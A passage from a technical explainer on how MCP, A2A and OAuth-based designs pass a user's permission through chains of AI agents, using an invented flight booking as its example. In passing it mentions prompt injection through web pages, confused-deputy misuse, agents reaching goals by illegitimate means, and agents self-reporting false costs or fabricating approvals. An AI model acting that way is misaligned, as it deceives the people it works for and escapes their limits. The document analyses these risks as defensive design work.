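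Model Context Protocol acknowledges that this binding works only if the authorization server supports it. Clients MUST send the parameter anyway, but an older authorization server may ignore it and issue a token with no stated audience. A conforming booking server then has to verify some other way that the token was meant for it, or refuse the call.

MCP servers also MUST NOT accept or forward any other tokens. If the booking server gets its prices from another company's fare service, it can't pass along the travel agent's token and has to obtain a separate one from the fare service's authorization server. *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban, two of which concern records. If the booking server forwarded that token, the fare service's logs could show the wrong party as the source of the request. And a server that accepts tokens issued for another service may be unable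 to read them, in which case it can't tell its clients apart. Forwarding can also bypass controls such as rate limits.

The ban makes each company's log a more reliable record of who called, but it also prevents Ana's permission from being passed beyond the booking server. The fare service receives a token that belongs to the booking server and contains nothing about what Ana allowed. Passing her permission on requires a separate mechanism.

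Audience binding restricts which servers accept a token, but not who can use it. A thief who copies the token from the travel agent's storage can send it to the booking server, and the request will look legitimate. Clients and servers therefore MUST store tokens securely, and authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived tokens.

### How scopes accumulate

A valid token can still lack a scope that the next call needs. The booking server then SHOULD return HTTP status 403 ("forbidden"), the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes the operation requires. A client acting for a user SHOULD respond with step-up authorization, MCP's term for sending the user back to the authorization server to approve a larger set of scopes. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) dates this kind of incremental consent to the November 2025 revision.

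The larger set is the union of the old and new scopes. If R is the set the client has requested so far and C is the set named in the latest refusal, the client next requests R ∪ C. A union never removes anything, so the set can only stay the same or grow. With invented scope names, Ana's trip might go like this:

| What the travel agent does | Scope the server names | Scopes the travel agent requests |
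|---|---|---|
| Searches for fares | `flights:read` | `flights:read` |
| Checks Ana's bookings for a clash | `bookings:read` | `flights:read bookings:read` |
| Buys the ticket | `bookings:write` | `flights:read bookings:read bookings:write` |
| Adds her passport number | `profile:write` | `flights:read bookings:read bookings:write profile:write` |

If the travel agent then searches for another fare, its token still allows it to buy tickets and edit Ana's profile, because the flow has no step for a client to give up a scope.

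The client requests the union because a new token with only `bookings:write` would fail at the next fare search, and Ana would have to return to the consent page. Servers need to name only the scopes for the current operation, so the client has to keep track of the rest. But the step-up flow is a SHOULD, so a client may handle the error differently, for example by keeping a read-only token for searches and using a separate token for the purchase. This would limit the damage from a mistaken call, but it would make the software more complicated and perhaps interrupt Ana more often.

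The specification is inconsistent about which old scopes to include. One passage recommends adding the scopes that the user previously *granted*, while the step-up procedure uses those that the client previously *requested*. If Ana refused `profile:write` and approved the rest, the travel agent following the step-up procedure requests `profile:write` again the next time it needs another scope.

It's also unclear when the accumulation should end. Version 2026-07-28 has no protocol-level sessions, so the set lasts as long as the client stores it and the authorization server accepts the grant. Some authorization servers issue a refresh token, which a client can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again. Ana's next trip, in November, could therefore begin with all four scopes from October.

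Still, step-up authorization is better for accountability than requesting every scope at the start. Each approval can leave a dated entry at the authorization server, which could show an investigator when the travel agent gained permission to buy. That advantage disappears if the first refusal specifies no scopes and the metadata file lists them all, because the client then SHOULD request the whole list. Under MCP, the list is meant to be minimal, but a careless operator could put every scope in it.

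A server can also use scopes to decide which tools a client sees. The response to `tools/list` MAY depend on the caller's authorization, so the airline could hide `book_flight` from any client without `bookings:write`. An agent that isn't shown a tool is less likely to call it by mistake, but the server still has to check each call.

### What a scope leaves out

Suppose the travel agent holds a current token for the booking server with the scope `bookings:write`, and uses it to buy the Saturday ticket. Every check in the MCP flow succeeds. Ana's instruction contained limits that the token doesn't express:

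| Ana's limit | What the token contains |
|---|---|
| Under 400 euros | No amount |
| One ticket | No count. The same token works for a second purchase |
| A flight to Lisbon on Friday | No purpose, route or travel date |
| Permission for this trip only | An expiry time chosen by the authorization server, which a refresh token may extend |

A scope is just a string, so the airline could try to put more into it. MCP lets servers determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the booking server could require an extra scope for any fare above 400 euros. But the airline would set that threshold, and it wouldn't protect a customer whose limit was 350. The server could also generate a new scope for each purchase, with the date and price in its name. The authorization server would then have to parse these names and display them in terms Ana could understand, and the union rule would carry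 each one into later requests.

OAuth has a better tool for this in Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396 in 2023. A client sends a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds structured descriptions of what it wants to do. Each description has a `type`, and the service that defines the type decides which other fields it has. For Ana's ticket, an airline might define one like this:

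```json
[{"type": "flight_booking",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.airline.example"],
  "actions": ["book"],
  "from": "BER", "to": "LIS",
  "travel_date": "2026-10-16",
  "fare_below": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "400.00"},
  "max_purchases": 1}]
```

The first three fields come from the standard and the rest are invented. The authorization server can show Ana these details on the consent page and attach the approved version to the token. When the call for a 460-euro Saturday flight arrives, the booking server can compare it with the permission and refuse it. The server would also have to count purchases to enforce `max_purchases`. The standard provides a format for these details, but the airline industry would have to agree on the invented fields before one travel agent could use them with many airlines.

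MCP 2026-07-28 doesn't use RFC 9396. Its authorization section doesn't list the standard among the specifications it is based on, and the flow uses scopes throughout. An airline could still support `authorization_details`, or an optional MCP authorization extension could define it, but an ordinary MCP client wouldn't send it. A2A doesn't seem to use the standard either. An OAuth entry in an Agent Card lists the name and description of each scope and has no field for structured permissions.

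AGNTCY argues that permission should attach to a task rather than to an agent. It cites two incidents, neither in a production system, in which agents pursued legitimate goals by illegitimate means, and it blames authority that was broader than the task. AGNTCY has an interest in this argument because it offers a product that addresses the problem, but the Saturday ticket shows the same weakness without any misbehavior. The travel agent had standing permission to book flights, and nothing at the airline linked that permission to the one flight Ana wanted.

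### Access checks in A2A

A2A has no authorization flow. The travel agent's card declares which kinds of credential it accepts, and the assistant has to obtain one outside the protocol. Some kinds, such as API keys, contain no scopes. *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for its own A2A service, describes an API key by its name and whether it goes in the query, a header or a cookie, so only the company that issued the key knows what it allows.

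Even with OAuth, the scopes can be very broad. Google's service requires one of two scopes to follow a task's progress. One is `cloud-platform`, Google's general scope for its cloud services. Google can still restrict what a particular account may do through separate access rules, but the token alone contains little information about the task.

A2A 1.0 requires servers to check authorization for every operation and to limit results to what the caller may access. If another customer's assistant guesses the identifier of Ana's task, the travel agent's server must refuse to show it. This requirement is stronger than MCP's authorization rules, which are part of an optional component.

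The server determines what the check covers. Under the 2025 A2A Protocol specification, the server is responsible for authorizing requests once it has authenticated the client, and version 1.0 also leaves the permission model to each agent. A travel company could allow any paying customer to request any booking. Its server would then perform the required check on every request without ever checking Ana's price limit.

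### Pausing a task for authorization

An A2A agent can discover halfway through a task that it needs more permission. The 2025 specification describes the procedure:

1. The travel agent SHOULD move the task to the state `auth-required`.
2. It SHOULD attach a message with details of the authorization it needs.
3. The assistant obtains new credentials outside the protocol.
4. The assistant supplies them in a later message, and the work continues.

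The 2025 text already contains this state, although AGNTCY presents it as an addition in version 1.0 and the Agentic AI Foundation lists `AUTH_REQUIRED` among the changes in that version. Version 1.0 calls the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`.

According to AGNTCY, agents can pass a request for authorization back along a chain until it reaches someone who can decide. In Ana's case, the travel agent pauses, and her assistant receives the request and asks her on her phone. She could then decide with the actual flight and price in front of her, which she cannot do when granting an MCP or A2A scope in advance.

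According to AGNTCY, A2A 1.0 explicitly leaves undefined the scope of the permission an agent receives, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If Ana approves access to her airline account so the travel agent can finish one booking, the protocol has no common way to record that the access is for that booking only. The travel agent might reasonably treat the new credential as valid for the next task too.

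Developers have begun to fill in parts of the format themselves. Docs.rs' *a2a_rust/types/auth.rs*, the source code of a third-party library, defines a structure for the pause that includes an address for the user to visit, an authentication scheme, a list of scopes (which may be empty) and an explanation in plain language. Two companies that use this library can exchange these details automatically, but an agent built with other software might not recognize them.

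A2A also has a state for requesting more input, and the specification doesn't define which state to use for a question about price. If the travel agent treats "Is 460 euros all right?" as a request for input, the assistant sends Ana's approval as an ordinary message, perhaps just "yes". If the travel agent treats it as a request for authorization, the assistant may have to supply a credential, which is easier to verify but probably doesn't include the amount.

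### A person who can refuse

Human approval could supply the limits that tokens leave out. MCP recommends, with a SHOULD, having "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". The wording is the same in the 2024 text and on the current specification page.

The sentence recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require the application to ask first. An application with a stop button might satisfy it even if tool calls run too quickly for anyone to press it. The page for tools also has stronger recommendations. Applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts, and clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. If the travel agent followed that last recommendation and Ana were watching, she would see `2026-10-17` and `460` before the purchase.

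But Ana only uses the assistant, one hop before the travel agent. The travel agent is an MCP host on the travel company's computers, where there may be no screen and nobody watching. MCP's recommendations about "the user" fit a desktop application with one person in front of it, and they don't specify who the user is when another agent made the request. A travel company employee with a dashboard might count as the human in the loop, but that employee doesn't know Ana's limit.

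The client also has to decide which operations are sensitive. A server can provide annotations that describe a tool's behavior, but clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A cautious client could ask the user about every call, but the prompts would be so frequent that many people would stop reading them.

A `tools/call` request has no standard field to show whether a person approved it, so a call that Ana studied for ten minutes can look the same to the airline as one that nobody saw. The client SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, but the travel company keeps that log and may be a party to the dispute.

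### Elicitation and the evidence it leaves

The server can take the initiative by asking a question of its own through elicitation, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the current rules. When the travel agent calls `book_flight`, the booking server MAY hold back the ticket and return a request for more input, such as:

```json
{"method": "elicitation/create",
 "params": {
   "mode": "form",
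   "message": "Buy Berlin-Lisbon on Saturday 17 October for 460 euros?",
   "requestedSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"confirm": {"type": "boolean"}},
     "required": ["confirm"]}}}
```

The client shows the form to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached:

```json
{"action": "accept", "content": {"confirm": true}}
```

The other possible actions are `decline`, for an explicit refusal, and `cancel`, for a user who closed the form without choosing. The distinction is useful in a dispute. The repeated call MUST have a new request number, so the airline's log will contain two calls for one purchase. To connect them, the server can put its own identifier into `requestState`, a value that the client sends back with the answer.

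Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, clients that support elicitation MUST make clear which server is requesting information, offer options to decline and cancel, and let the user review a form before sending it. In the June 2025 version, which Glama reproduces, these were only recommendations (SHOULD).

The airline nevertheless receives only a statement by the client. The answer in the specification's examples has no signature, and the server can't determine whether Ana clicked a button, an employee did, or the travel agent's model filled in `true`. A client that invented the answer would violate MCP, but the message would look the same. If the call came with a token from Ana's login, the server can link the answer to her account, as servers MUST bind elicitation requests to the client and user identity, but this doesn't prove that she gave the answer.

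URL mode, which MCP added in November 2025, can produce better evidence. The server supplies a web address instead of a form, and the user opens it in a browser to deal with the server directly. The client MUST show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it in a way that keeps the client and the model from seeing what the user enters. The server MUST verify that the person who opens the page is the user it created the request for, usually by checking a login.

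The airline could use such a page to show Ana the date and price and record her click itself, which would give it first-hand evidence that someone logged in to her account approved this purchase. The `accept` that the client sends in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the airline has to rely on its own record of what happened there. Servers MUST use URL mode if they ask for payment credentials through elicitation, but they can sell a ticket without asking the user anything.

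URL mode also lets Ana authorize the booking server to access an account she holds with another company. The server can send her to that company's consent page and store the resulting token under her identity. The token never passes through the travel agent, and the booking server MUST NOT use the travel agent's credentials instead.

Both modes depend on being able to reach Ana. The airline's question goes to the travel agent, which would have to pause its A2A task and relay the question to the assistant. Neither protocol defines how to translate an MCP elicitation into an A2A request. MCP requires the travel agent to display the server's name and offer a way to decline, but it doesn't require this of the assistant, which is the only software Ana can see. The travel agent may also omit elicitation from its declared capabilities. The airline then MUST NOT send an elicitation request and has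 to decide whether to sell the ticket based on the token alone.

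## Passing permission through more than one agent

Even if every company in Ana's chain follows the rules for checking the credentials it receives, the airline can't tell that Ana set a limit of 400 euros.

Each check covers only two adjacent parties in the chain. The travel agent learns that the assistant is a customer in good standing, and the airline learns that the travel agent may make bookings. Neither check covers what Ana told the assistant, so the airline can't learn from them what she wanted.

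A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which a permission passes from the originator to whoever acts. Let P₀ be the set of actions that Ana allowed, P₁ the set that the assistant passed to the travel agent, and P₂ the set that the token at the airline permits. The chain protects Ana if each set lies inside the one before:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

Every purchase that P₂ permits is then one that Ana allowed. Narrowing a permission at each step, or at least never widening it, is called attenuation. The booking server checks only that the purchase is in P₂. In Ana's case, P₂ contains every booking the airline sells, P₀ contains a Friday flight under 400 euros, and no party compares the two.

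P₀, P₁ and P₂ would be hard to compare anyway, because the first is a sentence in a chat, the second is free text in an A2A message, and the third is a list of scopes. AGNTCY points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill or operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. Policy software at that hop can check who is calling but has no named operation to test against a rule. An MCP call at least includes the tool's name. AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller declares the skill, actions and resources involved. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, because otherwise a caller could claim any right. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

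### Valid rights used for the wrong person

Chains also worsen an older security problem, the confused deputy. This is a program that is misled into using its own valid rights for someone else. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the standard case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held a billing file. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

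The travel agent could end up in the same position. Suppose it holds one company-wide credential that lets it change any booking the travel company has made. Another customer sends it Ana's booking reference and asks it to move the flight. If the travel agent doesn't check whose booking it is, it passes the request on. To the airline, this looks like a permitted change from a regular business partner, because the airline has checked the travel agent's rights but not the customer's.

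An agent built on a language model is probably easier to mislead than a compiler, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. For example, a web page it reads while comparing fares can contain a sentence that looks like a request. MCP's rule that a proxy must get consent for each client guards against one version of this problem, but only at the proxy.

The Saturday ticket may have resulted from an ordinary mistake rather than a confused deputy. Sending evidence of the requester's rights along with the request is a partial remedy for both problems.

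### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth's standard for this is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, published in 2020. It lets a client trade one token for another and distinguishes two kinds of result.

With impersonation, the travel agent receives a token that identifies only Ana, so the airline can't distinguish the agent from Ana within the rights the token covers. With delegation, the token names Ana as the person whose rights are being used and the travel agent as the party using them.

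Either kind can help prevent the confused deputy problem, because a token for another customer wouldn't give access to Ana's booking. The two kinds leave different records. After an impersonated purchase, the airline's log shows Ana buying her own Saturday ticket, with no sign that software was involved. Neither kind implies attenuation, since Ana could delegate all her rights instead of just one.

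To see how an exchange works, suppose for simplicity that the assistant, the travel agent and the airline all trust one authorization server.

1. The assistant calls the travel agent with a token that names Ana as its subject and the assistant as the actor.
2. The travel agent sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`. It adds a token for itself, the `actor_token`, and names the booking server as the place where it wants to use the result.
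3. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Ana's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names in advance a party that is allowed to act for her.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for the booking server.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{"iss": "https://login.example",
 "aud": "https://mcp.airline.example",
 "sub": "ana@example.com",
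 "exp": 1791201900,
 "scope": "bookings:write",
 "act": {
   "sub": "https://travel.example/agent.json",
   "act": {
     "sub": "https://assistant.example/agent.json"}}}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `aud` the server that should accept the token, `sub` the person it concerns and `exp` the expiry time. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the travel agent. The `act` inside it identifies the previous actor, the assistant, and a longer chain would have more nested `act` claims. The airline receives a token issued for its own server, so the exchange is compatible with MCP's ban on forwarding tokens.

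### What the airline can rely on

RFC 8693 requires a receiver to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only". The airline may therefore refuse the purchase because it doesn't accept this travel agent, but it would violate the standard if it refused bookings because they came through a particular assistant earlier in the chain. An investigator can still use the names of earlier actors to decide whom to ask next.

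They have limits as evidence, though. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the chain is the server's record, and the assistant has signed none of it. The server may also leave the chain out, because it controls whether a token names both parties. A client that sends only the `subject_token` can get only an impersonation token, which does not name both parties.

Also, an `act` claim only identifies a party. Expiry times and audiences have no meaning inside it, so the sample token shows who handled Ana's request but not what permission each of them held. The standard doesn't require each exchange to narrow the permission. It suggests restricted scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but leaves the decision to the authorization server. Ana's 400 euros would appear in the token only if somebody added them, for example as structured authorization details.

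AGNTCY has sketched a more detailed token that combines nested `act` claims with the identifier of the A2A task, the permitted action, the resource and a key that the caller has to prove it holds. A server could then reject the token if it were used for a different action or by someone who stole it. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens today, and it acknowledges that a server couldn't enforce the user's objective, because the objective is written in prose.

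Neither MCP 2026-07-28 nor A2A 1.0 requires token exchange. Core MCP has no rule for passing a user's permission beyond one server. A2A leaves this to implementers, along with the meaning of any permission an agent obtains during a task. Its working draft adds that a credential obtained while a task is paused doesn't automatically cover later messages in that task. So if Ana approves a seat reservation halfway through, the travel agent can't assume she has also approved the fare.

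### Drafts at the IETF

Several authors are trying to make the `act` claim a dependable record. Most of their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which carry no official approval. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors without common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating them. One company's server may keep the whole chain while the next drops everything except the latest actor. Their draft defines six profiles, in declared and verified forms, which show a receiver the whole chain, a subset of it, or only the current actor. The choice affects Ana's privacy because a full chain would show each airline which assistant she uses.

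A related April draft, available through the IETF (2026), lists MCP and A2A among the systems with this gap. It also defines when nested actors become authoritative, whereas RFC 8693 treats them as informational only. An airline that adopted such a profile could base a decision on the assistant's presence in the chain.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) covers agents that act on behalf of users across organizational boundaries. McGuinness points out that OAuth systems use several kinds of signed token, but no common profile sets out how each should represent the relationship between a user and an agent or mark what type of entity the actor is. The type matters because `act` can name a person, a server or an AI agent, and the airline may want different rules for each.

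The draft closest to becoming a standard, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), covers a narrower problem. It is designed to keep the facts of a request intact while the request passes through many programs inside one trust domain, meaning a group of systems under common security controls. When the travel agent's call arrives at the airline's outer gateway, the gateway trades the access token for a transaction token, a signed record that should last minutes at most. The record contains a transaction identifier, the user, the purpose, and fields that must not change, such as the date and fare. Each internal program checks the token and MUST pass it on unmodified. A program can request a replacement, but the issuing service MUST NOT expand the permitted actions or change the user or the transaction identifier.

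If a faulty pricing program at the airline changed 460 euros to 640, the ticketing program could compare the figure with the signed one and refuse. But the gateway takes the date and price from the call it receives. The travel agent asked for Saturday at 460 euros, so the airline's systems would enforce the wrong date and price. The token would include Ana's own limit only if an earlier party had sent it.

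A transaction token is also invalid outside its trust domain, and every hop between Ana's assistant, the travel agent and the airline crosses from one domain to another. The draft recommends a companion specification on identity chaining for those crossings. In outline, the first company's authorization server issues a signed grant addressed to the second company's authorization server, which exchanges it for its own access token. This works only if the second company trusts the first company's server. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of both drafts, which suggests that developers can build them, but not yet that products from different companies would work together.

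*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds two fields to the transaction token. `actor` identifies the agent performing the action, and `principal` identifies "the human or system entity" that started it. Because a principal can be a system, the travel company could list Ana's assistant without naming Ana. In one version of this IETF draft, an autonomous agent that operates independently MAY omit the principal. That is awkward for accountability, because an investigator would particularly want the name of a responsible company when an agent runs without a user.

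| Draft | Standing | Latest known version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | OAuth working group draft. The group has reached consensus and a write-up is pending, with submission to the IETF's steering group planned for December 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 31 January 2027 |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
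| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | Individual draft | May 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft | 30 April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |

### Enterprise-managed authorization in MCP

Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional MCP extension, uses token exchange. It suits a company whose employees reach many MCP servers through one AI application. Suppose Ana is using her employer's AI assistant to book a business trip, and the employer has an account with a travel service that runs an MCP server.

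1. Ana logs in through her employer's identity provider, the system that manages its staff accounts.
2. The assistant exchanges the proof of her login for a short-lived signed grant addressed to the travel service's authorization server. The identity provider issues the grant only if company policy lets this application use this service for Ana.
3. The assistant presents the grant to that authorization server, which trusts the employer's identity provider and returns an ordinary access token.

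Ana doesn't have to approve each server, because her employer has made that decision for her. The employer can also see in one place which applications obtained access for which employees, and can refuse access there. The travel service can connect the call to an employee and a company, so it knows more about the call than the airline knew about the Saturday ticket.

But the grant covers only one connection between an application and a server. If the travel service then hands the work to another agent, the extension doesn't record that handoff, and the access token still expresses permission as scopes. The extension also depends on an identity provider that both sides trust, and for a private trip, Ana and the airline probably don't share one.

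### Permissions that the holder can narrow

In all these OAuth designs, an agent has to ask an authorization server for a new token before it can pass on a narrower permission. Another family of designs lets the agent narrow the token without asking the server.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. According to Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, the paper's Delegation Capability Tokens build on macaroons, a token design from 2014. A macaroon starts with an identifier and a secret key *k* that the issuer holds. Each restriction, or caveat, adds a step to a computation with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short value that nobody can work backwards from:

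- s₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "destination is Lisbon")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "fare below 400 euros")

The travel agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂. It can add a third caveat by computing s₃ from s₂, without contacting anybody. It can't remove the price limit, because that would require s₁, which it can't recover. The airline, which holds *k*, repeats the computation, compares the result and checks that the purchase satisfies every caveat.

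Prakash objects that macaroon caveats are too simple for conditions such as budgets. That seems overstated, since an airline can interpret "fare below 400 euros" if both sides agree on its meaning. His more serious objection for accountability is that every party that can verify a macaroon holds the secret key and could forge one. If Ana and the airline went to court, the token would be weak evidence for the airline, which could have produced one with any limit it liked. Prakash also notes that the DeepMind paper came without a protocol or an implementation.

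### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash, who works at the Indian School of Business, designed the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) to meet both objections. It uses public-key signatures, so the airline could verify a token without being able to forge one. A single token grows as the work proceeds, and each party appends a signed block:

- The authority block comes first. The person or system that starts the chain signs it, and it sets the permitted tools, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and the greatest number of delegations.
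- A delegation block names who is delegating to whom, narrows the permission and has to include a reason. The delegating agent signs it. Verification fails if the block widens any permission in an earlier block.
- A completion block is optional. The agent that did the work signs it and can record the cost, the status and a hash of the result, which is a short value that changes if the result does.

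For Ana's trip, a token might contain the following (all values are invented):

```text
Block 0, authority: signed by Ana's account system
  tools: search_flights, book_flight, book_hotel
  budget: 45000    max_depth: 3    expires: in 30 minutes
Block 1, delegation: signed by the assistant
  delegate: aip:web:travel.example/agents/booking
  tools: search_flights, book_flight    budget: 45000
  context: "Flight to Lisbon, Friday 16 October"
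Block 2, completion: signed by the travel agent
  status: completed    cost_usd: 517.50
```

The assistant has dropped the right to book hotels, and the travel agent can't restore it. AIP budgets are in US cents, so somebody has to convert Ana's 400 euros, here to 450 dollars. The token goes in the task's metadata in A2A and in its own HTTP header in MCP. An identifier that starts with `aip:web` points to a file of public keys on the agent's domain. A short-lived sub-agent can instead use a public key as its identifier. This would let an investigator tell one running copy from another, which neither MCP nor A2A provides for.

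OAuth token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested `act` claims, although Prakash maintains that it leaves no record. The difference from AIP is therefore smaller than he suggests. In AIP, however, each delegating agent signs its own step, and an authorization server cannot omit that step.

The budget is a ceiling for one token, but the verifier in Prakash's design doesn't add up what the agent spends. It checks that the declared amount isn't negative, and the server's own software has to keep track of the total. If the airline only compared each fare with the ceiling, it would refuse the Saturday ticket but could still sell the travel agent two tickets for 390 euros each. The profile that Prakash recommends as the default has rules for tools, budget, depth and the token's expiry, but none for the day of a flight. Ana's "Friday" would then appear only in the context field,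 which a program can check for emptiness but not easily for meaning.

Prakash measured the scheme's overhead. Each delegation block added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five blocks stayed under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to verify. An MCP call without authentication took 0.30 ms. AIP's compact format, which covers only one hop, added 0.22 ms, and the chained format added 0.18 ms. In ten runs of a two-agent task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 ms out of about 2.7 seconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, although the calls stayed on a single computer and the tests included no ordinary OAuth system for comparison.

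He also attempted six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. A server without any authentication rejected none, and ordinary signed tokens in the common JWT format stopped four of the six attacks:

| Attack | Rejected by AIP | Rejected with an ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool outside the delegated permission | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Delegating again after reaching the depth limit | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
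| Using an expired token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Using a token signed with the wrong key | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Delegating with an empty context field | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Altering the token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The designer ran these tests on his own software, and they show that it enforces its own rules. The 600 tests are weaker evidence than they sound, because a signature check that rejects one altered token will almost certainly reject the next 99. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that ordinary tokens don't have, so the comparison was almost certain to favor AIP. An agent could also pass the context check by writing "booking" in the field. The tests did not include attacks that mislead an agent into misusing a tool it is allowed to use, which Prakash places outside the scope of the token.

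Completion blocks need similar caution because an agent can leave them out and, by default, reports on its own work. If the travel agent honestly recorded a cost of 517.50 dollars, an auditor could see that it exceeded the ceiling of 450. But if the agent recorded 440, the signature would show who made the statement, not that it was false. AIP allows the delegating agent or an outside party to countersign the block but doesn't require it.

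### When the signatures are valid and the ticket is wrong

If all the companies had adopted AIP, or something equally strict, and verified every block, they might or might not have caught the mistake, depending on where it happened.

| What went wrong | What the chain would show |
|---|---|
| The travel agent tried to raise the budget | Verification fails, and the signature on the block points to the travel agent |
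| Ana's assistant misheard 400 as 500 | A valid chain with a limit of 500 |
| The assistant left out "Friday" | A valid chain that permits any day |
| The travel agent read "Friday" and booked Saturday | A valid chain, with "Friday" in a text field |

The software catches only the first mistake. A careful person could spot the last one by reading the context field, but probably only after the purchase. In the other two cases, the record is wrong from the start, and every later party can prove that it stayed within a permission Ana never gave. A valid chain shows that somebody passed a permission on, but not that the recipient understood the instruction or carried it out faithfully.

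Tomašev and colleagues explain how such mistakes spread using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organizations for the range of orders a subordinate follows without thinking about them. An AI agent that accepts any request its safety filters don't block has a wide zone, and in a chain of such agents a small misunderstanding passes unchallenged from the first hop to the last. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and check with the delegator or a person. For Ana, a question from the travel agent such as "Is any day all right?" would have helped more than another signature. An assistant that asked about every doubt would be tiresome to use, so somebody still has to decide which doubts are worth a question.

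A valid chain doesn't settle legal responsibility either. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it or who is liable for the result. They have a solution to promote, a registry that ties each agent to a legal person, but the distinction holds without it. Even if the assistant's operator signed the authority block, a court would still have to decide whether the assistant's misheard "500" binds Ana.

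A person's attention is therefore most useful at the first block. If Ana saw "Lisbon, Friday 16 October, under 400 euros" on her screen and signed those words with her own key, a later party could not blame a mistake on what the assistant had heard. AP2's mandates apply this idea to purchases.

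## Stopping work: cancellation, revocation and reversal

Ana can still try to stop the work after a wrong instruction has passed down the chain with valid credentials. Suppose she sees "Saturday" on her screen and presses a stop button. She probably wants to cancel the purchase and revoke the travel agent's permission to buy anything else. If the airline has already issued the ticket, she also wants somebody to reverse it.

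Cancellation ends a request that is still in progress. Revocation withdraws the permission behind it, so that later requests fail. Reversal undoes a finished action. Reversing a ticket purchase, for example, takes a second transaction, often with a fee. An app can offer one button for all three, but MCP and A2A define a common mechanism only for cancellation, and neither guarantees that a cancellation will succeed.

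| Act | MCP through 2025-11-25 | MCP 2026-07-28 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a request | A message that the receiver SHOULD honor | Over HTTP, the server MUST treat a disconnect as cancellation. Stopping the work is a SHOULD | An operation that every agent offers and that may fail |
| Pass the cancellation on | No duty | No duty | No duty in the cancel operation |
| Revoke the permission | Left to the authorization server | Left to the authorization server | Left to implementers |
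| Undo the result | Absent, though a server may offer a tool for it | Absent, though a server may offer a tool for it | Absent, though the client may open a new task |

### A message the server may ignore

In the 2025 versions of MCP, the travel agent cancels a request by sending a notification, a type of message that gets no reply:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/cancelled",
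 "params": {"requestId": 7,
            "reason": "User requested cancellation"}}
```

Under the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation notification SHOULD stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. It MAY ignore the notification if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The November 2025 version keeps these rules and adds a separate method for cancelling tasks. Neither version defines which requests a server can't cancel, so an airline running a server could decide that ticket purchases are among them.

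Because the notification gets no reply, the travel agent can't tell whether the booking server stopped, ignored the notification or never received it. The sender also SHOULD ignore any response that arrives late, even though it may be the only message with the ticket number. Applications SHOULD show that somebody has requested cancellation, but no clause covers showing whether it succeeded.

In these versions, a lost connection did not count as cancellation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), servers SHOULD NOT interpret a disconnect as the client canceling its request. jspahrsummers (2025), a developer who worked on the HTTP rules, titled one change "Disconnection shouldn't be cancellation". A server could also make its response stream resumable, so that if the travel agent lost its connection just after calling the booking server, it could reconnect, cite the last event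 it had received and collect the result of its original call.

### When a disconnect counts as cancellation

Version 2026-07-28 reverses this rule for servers on the web. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) lets a server answer a call with a stream of events used only for that call. If the client closes the stream, the server MUST treat this as cancellation, SHOULD stop work as soon as practical and MUST NOT send further messages about the request. Local servers that use stdio have no separate stream for each call, so their clients MUST still send a cancellation notification.

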